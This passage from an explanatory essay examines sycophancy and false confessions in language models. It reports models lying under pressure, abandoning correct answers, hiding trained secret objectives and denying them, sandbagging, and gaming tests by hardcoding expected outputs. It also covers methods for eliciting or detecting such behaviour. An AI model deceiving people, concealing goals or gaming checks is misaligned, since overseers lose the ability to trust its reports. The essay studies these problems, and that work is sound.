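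Of the ten models with listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. Across a larger set, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are no guide to current rates. An AI judge classified the answers, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86 per cent of a sample of 150.

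MASK covers a different kind of pressure from "Are you sure?" In many of its examples, the user asks for a falsehood that would deceive someone else. A model that writes a false press statement on request may still stick to the truth when a user doubts it, and the reverse is also possible.

There is less evidence on the user's tone. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to questions from a sycophancy test. Encouragement written by people helped most, raising accuracy by about 2 per cent, and anger made almost no difference. None of the four is a threat of harm or a promise of payment, so the result is weak evidence of whether those would work.

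### Where the behaviour comes from

To build a chat model, developers first train a "base" model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, in preference training, they adjust it towards replies that human raters prefer, or that models imitating those raters score higher.

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters in the last stage of training tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement. Sharma and colleagues found support for this, but other researchers had already found base models, which have not had this training, agreeing with users' stated opinions.

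Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, most of them at more than one stage of training, and think each side was right about a different behaviour. Base models already moved towards B when the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Both they and the models trained from them moved more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so part of the shift may be little more than repetition of a nearby word.

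By contrast, the three base models available for testing mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, and almost always kept those they held most firmly. Every later version dropped answers more often than its base. In one model family, the behaviour peaked after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it, while in another it grew at every stage. Human approval can't be the whole explanation if the behaviour appears before preference training begins.

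The evidence on base models is unsettled. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which smaller base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, and another which found that most of the growth in this tendency came during preference training. Base models are not trained to hold a conversation, so results may depend heavily on how researchers present the challenge.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in three small models. They copied a head's activity from a conversation without the user's opinion into one with it to find which heads changed the answer. In Llama 3.1, which processes text through 32 layers in sequence, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, and the model settled on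 an answer only from layer 17. Disabling a few early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. In the other two models, the effect was spread over more heads.

A bare "Are you sure?" involved largely different heads. Several of them carried the original correct answer just as the model was about to give another, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. If so, the model still contains the correct answer when it gives a different one. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, but it fits Huang and Zhang's findings on behaviour and Yao and colleagues' findings on training, which also suggest that giving way to doubt and giving way to a stated opinion are separate problems.

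### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy to apply is a better prompt. When Pokharel and Agrawal told models to put accuracy before agreement, the capitulation rate fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini but barely changed for Llama 3.1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by 13 to 33 points across all three models, and having them translate the question into English and reason in English usually worked slightly better. These results call for caution, because in the image experiments the reasoning itself changed under pressure.

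A written calculation can make a model less likely to drop its answer, even when the answer is wrong. When Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer with a full, correct calculation, it dropped the answer only 4 to 6 points more often when challenged than when not challenged. Without the calculation, the difference was 17 to 32 points. But a calculation containing an error also made the model less likely to drop the wrong answer when the user merely expressed doubt. When they tried new problems, it was uncertain whether a correct calculation still helped the model keep its answer.

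Other researchers have tried to remove the behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a single pattern of activity that accompanies giving way, and found a usable one only in models above a certain size. Removing it from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters cut reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter.

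Training is more powerful but can make a model too resistant to correction. Ma and colleagues tested four small models with two kinds of message. One suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason, and the other supplied a reference note containing the evidence. Before any special training, the models dropped 17 to 74 per cent of their correct answers after the unsupported suggestion and corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their wrong answers after the note. When the user presented the same note as his own opinion, the models corrected fewer.

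The researchers then trained the models to keep their answers when challenged. On a fact-checking task, this lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 dropped correct answers by 33 points, but it also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing the evidence by about 50 points. Training it to respond to evidence made it drop more correct answers on other questions. Training for both at once helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve both behaviours on at least one of the four sets of questions. The two behaviours seem to share many of the same mechanisms inside the model, which may be why changing one often disturbs the other.

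Yao and colleagues are more hopeful. They want a model to keep an answer it is confident in when someone objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source over a discredited one, and give way more easily when it is unsure. No model they tested did all three, but at least one model did each.

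## False confessions by language models

A model's reports about its own conduct or aims are much harder to check than its factual claims, which anyone can look up. Researchers who suspect that a model is hiding something therefore sometimes question it and look for an admission, but models also admit to things they have not done.

### Heaton's interrogation of ChatGPT

In 2026 Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend trying to get a false confession out of ChatGPT. The Intercept, an American news site, published an account of the attempt. Because a chatbot could not plausibly have committed murder, Heaton accused it of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts. He then worked through the tactics of the Reid technique.

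ChatGPT denied the accusation. Heaton bargained, telling it that things would "go a lot better for you if you just admit what you did." That failed too. Knox (2026), in *A Chatbot’s False Confession*, quotes one of the replies: "I won't produce a false confession, because that won't get you truth or accountability." (Amanda Knox spent nearly four years in an Italian prison after police coerced a false confession from her.)

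Heaton then falsely claimed that a real OpenAI employee, whose name he had looked up, had told him about an architectural flaw that had let ChatGPT into his email. According to Heaton, ChatGPT still treated the accusation as impossible but conceded that it could not prove his claims wrong. Finally, he drafted a confession, asked ChatGPT to sign it, and eventually found wording that it would endorse.

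The final statement begins with a supposed finding by OpenAI. According to the statement, the company's investigation "concluded that an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session initiated unauthorized texts" because of an architectural flaw. The statement continues, "I accept this conclusion", and offers to help the technical team prevent a recurrence.

ChatGPT made a hedged false admission that falls short of a full confession. The statement names "an OpenAI system" as the culprit instead of "I", takes its claim about the texts from the investigation, and doesn't describe how or when anything happened. A detective following the Reid steps would have gone on to draw out those details. Still, Drizin and Leo's collection includes statements like this, and a prosecutor would use one in which a suspect accepted a finding of guilt.

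If the investigation had taken place, it would have been reasonable for the model to accept the finding, because OpenAI has records that a model can't see from a single conversation. The mistake was to treat Heaton's claim as if it came from OpenAI.

The experiment is weak evidence of what caused the admission. Heaton said he "just started playing around", and The Intercept's article gives neither the version of ChatGPT nor the full conversation. He did not test whether ChatGPT would have endorsed the same careful wording at the start, without the bargaining or the lie. The admission followed the lie, as Marty Tankleff's did, but everything Heaton had typed before was still part of the conversation and could also have contributed.

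Saul Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks human weaknesses such as stress and fatigue, and asked who isn't vulnerable if even a chatbot can be induced to confess. In *Why would ChatGPT "confess" to a crime it didn't commit?*, his own version of the article, Balko calls ChatGPT "hyper-rational" and concludes that humans stand little chance. He discloses that he is a journalism fellow at Heaton's research centre. His conclusion doesn't follow, because although ChatGPT doesn't get tired, its training may make it agree with users too readily. We can therefore infer little from its failure about how long a rested adult would hold out.

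Some of the coverage was wrong. Landes's *ChatGPT Just Confessed to Murder It Couldn’t Commit* described a detailed confession to a homicide from decades ago, but Heaton never accused ChatGPT of killing anyone.

### Admissions without any pressure

To measure a false-confession rate, researchers need many questions and a model they know to be innocent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, met both conditions while testing lie detectors for language models. Some of its questions came from work on AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to have a secret behaviour and deny it. The study asked three ordinary models without this training about four of the behaviours. The table shows how often each model admitted to each behaviour, out of 40 questions per behaviour.

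| Behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Giving only praise to researchers at the AI company Anthropic | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Promoting itself | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total, out of 160 | 31 (19%) | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (2.5%) |

Cooney and colleagues say Llama made false admissions at roughly eight times the rate of the Qwen models. That is right for Qwen 3.6, but Llama made 31 times as many as Qwen 3.5.

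The test involved no threats, false evidence or repeated accusations, so Llama's admissions can't have resulted from coercion. A few may have been partly true, since chatbots sometimes invent citations without any special training. The answers about Anthropic's researchers are harder to explain in this way.

Another set of questions gives more reason to think that Llama's answers were not based on knowledge of itself. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues got the same two answers from a version of Llama that did have such an objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

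Eleven of the questions in Cooney and colleagues' table concerned things that were true of the trained version and false of the ordinary one. The trained version admitted to three of them and the ordinary one to four. Diagnosticity, the ratio of true to false admissions, was 0.75, which would make an admission slight evidence of innocence. With so few questions, it is safer to conclude that the admissions were worthless as evidence. Cooney and colleagues suspect that the trained version could not report its own objective, so its denials may not have been lies.

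Researchers asked language models 11 questions about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Llama 3.3 made three false admissions, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made six. Google's Gemma 3 and two open models from OpenAI made none. One model that its developers had trained to sandbag admitted to some of it, but also falsely answered yes when asked whether it was trained to attack humanity. Because false admissions varied between models, a rate measured on one model can't be assumed for another.

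### A control model that invented its own misconduct

Pressure made the problem of false confessions much worse in an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) wanted to get secrets out of models that hide them. They used distillation, training one model, the student, on the ordinary answers of another, the teacher. They hoped the student would pick up the teacher's secret faster than its habit of concealing it.

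The teachers were 14 AuditBench models, each with a different secret, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The students started as Llama 3.3 70B, the same model the teachers were made from. Under the most forceful of three sets of instructions, the teachers revealed their secret in 22 per cent of answers on average, and the students in 65 per cent. The students' figure is the highest from 35 stages of training, but simulating a similar advantage for the teachers raised their figure only to 26 per cent.

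Those instructions told the model that it had a specific goal that set it apart from other models. They also told it, "Never claim that you have no special goal". A model with no such goal can't obey this and tell the truth. The Reid technique's alternative question has the same flaw, because it offers the suspect two answers that both admit guilt.

Prasanna and colleagues trained a control student model on a teacher model with no secret. When asked what it would admit in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, the student falsely claimed that its goal was to copy itself and gather data at the expense of helping users, and that it might introduce errors on purpose to keep a conversation going. Llama also invented a goal before any distillation, usually that of maximising user engagement, so the false confessions were mostly due to the instructions.

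The next table compares how often the students and the control named each secret.

| Secret | Student trained to have it | Control | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making users emotionally attached | 100% | 16.5% | 6 |
| Promoting itself | 97% | 16.5% | 6 |
| The other twelve, on average | about 59% | at most 1.5% | at least 39 |

An admission of self-promotion is much weaker evidence than most other admissions, because innocent models often invent similar goals. Reading the admissions would not reveal this, since the invented ones are just as fluent and specific as true ones.

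Prasanna and colleagues also gave sets of 50 answers to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without telling it which secret to look for. From answers given under the forceful instructions, the auditor wrongly attributed a hidden behaviour to the control in 82 per cent of trials and to the original Llama in 92 per cent. It still did so in 47 per cent of trials when the instructions gave Llama only a fictional name and mentioned no goal. The researchers had warned the auditor that innocent models invent goals, but they had also told it to be decisive even if the evidence was weak, which probably raised the number of false accusations.

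These results show why a model's admission is weak evidence without an innocent control. Even if a suspect model admits to a secret goal in 90 per cent of its answers, an innocent copy might do the same. A company can find out only by testing an innocent model that is as similar as possible to the suspect, with the same instructions, questions and scoring method.

A true admission can also include false details. One teacher model had a secret habit of hiding messages about AI welfare in data. Its student often described a related habit correctly, but sometimes gave a false reason for it, such as helping developers find bugs. An investigator who confirmed the behaviour might believe the reason too.

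### Training models to confess

Some developers want models to report their own misconduct without an interrogation. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a training method for this, which it called "confessions". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method as an early proof of concept.

The model first answers the user, then receives a separate instruction to write a report. According to Quartz, the model uses the report to list every instruction it was under, including implied ones, state whether it followed each one, and flag any rule-breaking or attempt to game its reward. During training, a separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. The answer has its own reward, based on correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, and nothing in the report can reduce that reward.

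Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It cheats by copying the expected results into the program, and the scoring system doesn't notice, so the answer earns a high reward. If the model then reports what it did, it earns a second reward for honesty and keeps the first. Researchers at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line that lets a culprit collect a reward for turning himself in and keep the proceeds of his crime. They hypothesize that the honesty reward will be harder to game than the reward for the answer.

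OpenAI's method removes the later punishment from the simple decision model of confession. That alone would make false confessions easier as well as true ones. An innocent model is protected because it should also earn a reward for truthfully reporting that it did nothing wrong, whereas a suspect gets no such reward from an interrogator who treats every denial as resistance. This protection depends on the reward model recognising truthful denials. If it tended to rate confessions as true and denials as false, training would teach the language model to confess falsely.

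*Split Personality Training* describes the method as having a low rate of false negatives, meaning the model seldom misbehaved without confessing. This is useful, but a model that confessed after every answer would have no false negatives, so the rate of false confessions matters just as much, especially if misconduct is rare.

When a model rarely misbehaves, even a low rate of false confession can make most of its confessions false. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 answers and confesses to 19 of them. If it also confesses falsely after 5 per cent of the other 980, it makes 49 false confessions, and only 28 per cent of all its confessions are true. If the false rate is 0.5 per cent, it makes about 5 false confessions, and 79 per cent of all its confessions are true.

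*Split Personality Training* (2026) also summarises work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The training carried over to admitting hidden objectives. This is encouraging, but any such result needs a comparison with innocent models, because the training might have made a model more likely to admit to anything. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 per cent.

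### How far the human comparison goes

Many suspects make compliant false confessions to escape stress, but nothing shows that a model gains relief when questioning stops, so the resemblance here is only outward. Questioners cannot deprive a model of sleep or food, and Heaton's attempts at bargaining failed. Whatever makes a model likely to give in was there before the conversation began.

False evidence can make denial seem hopeless to an innocent person, or make him doubt his own innocence. Only the second effect has a plausible counterpart in a model. A claim in the conversation can change what the model treats as probable, and the model often cannot check it. If Heaton's lie produced the confession, it probably did so in this way, and the human and model cases would then partly share a cause. A controlled comparison with and without the lie could test this.

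The parallel with distrust of one's own memory is more doubtful. Peter Reilly remembered what he had done on the night his mother died until the police persuaded him to doubt his memory. A model usually has no memory of other conversations, and it may have little information about its own habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did. When the researchers asked directly, the average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.16 when they asked about AI assistants in general, which suggests that the models were mostly drawing on general knowledge about assistants.

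In the same experiments the models tended to understate their harmful behaviour, so poor self-knowledge can produce false denials as well as false admissions. How well models know themselves is not settled, because *Split Personality Training* cites other experiments in which models did have some privileged access to information about themselves. Still, both Reilly and a model can end up relying on the questioner because they lack a record they trust, although Reilly had a better source than a model does and lost confidence in it.

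Contamination is the closest parallel with human false confessions. Detectives have supplied details that later appeared in suspects' confessions, and Heaton supplied the "architectural flaw" that appears in ChatGPT's statement. Prasanna and colleagues found that the wording of a question largely determined the details of the control's invented goals. A suspect remembers what he has heard, while a model works from the text of the conversation, but in both cases the details come from the questioner. A tester can search the complete conversation with a model to see who mentioned a detail first, which Garrett could do in only one of his cases.

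People and models can both learn to agree, but in different ways. A suspect may have spent his life deferring to authority, and he also cares what the detective in front of him thinks. A model's readiness to agree seems to come from its training, and only partly from the stage that rewards answers people prefer. A model may also make a false admission because it is following instructions, which is closer to playing a part than to breaking down under questioning. The control made such an admission when told never to deny having a goal.

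### What testers can do that interrogators cannot

A suspect can't forget his first interrogation. The FBI agents at Guantánamo were friendly, but the men they questioned still remembered being interrogated by the CIA. With a language model, a tester can open a new session, and the earlier questioning won't affect the answers as long as no saved memory carries over. The tester can also repeat the same question many times.

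In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked the same questions of Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. The models often gave false answers about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes gave true ones. The researchers collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

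Repeating the question can also help expose an invented confession. Prasanna and colleagues told their auditor that innocent models usually name a different goal each time, while models with a real secret keep returning to it. But the original Llama often named maximising engagement, so a tester who relied on repetition alone could mistake this invention for a real secret. An innocent control would show that Llama gives this answer even without a secret goal.

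Testers can also change one part of a conversation at a time, such as removing the false evidence or replacing "hidden" with "secret", and see whether the model's answer changes. An interrogator who has already lied to a suspect can't find out what that suspect would have said without the lie.

Researchers can also look beyond a model's answers for signs of lying. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie about hidden behaviours that they discussed openly in their written reasoning. An AI judge that read this reasoning scored 0.82 at distinguishing lies from honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods that used the models' internal activity or the probabilities of their answers scored only 0.50 to 0.65. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model knew, so a model that reasoned less openly would be harder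 to catch.

The best evidence on an accusation like Heaton's would be a record of what the system did, and ChatGPT's answers would add little to it. Researchers could test whether his tactics work by adapting the cheating study by Russano and colleagues. They could give a model access to a test mailbox and arrange for it to send an unauthorised message in half the trials. They could then make the same accusation in every trial, adding a false claim about an OpenAI employee in some. Comparing the guilty and innocent trials would show whether the false claim produced more true admissions, more false ones or both.
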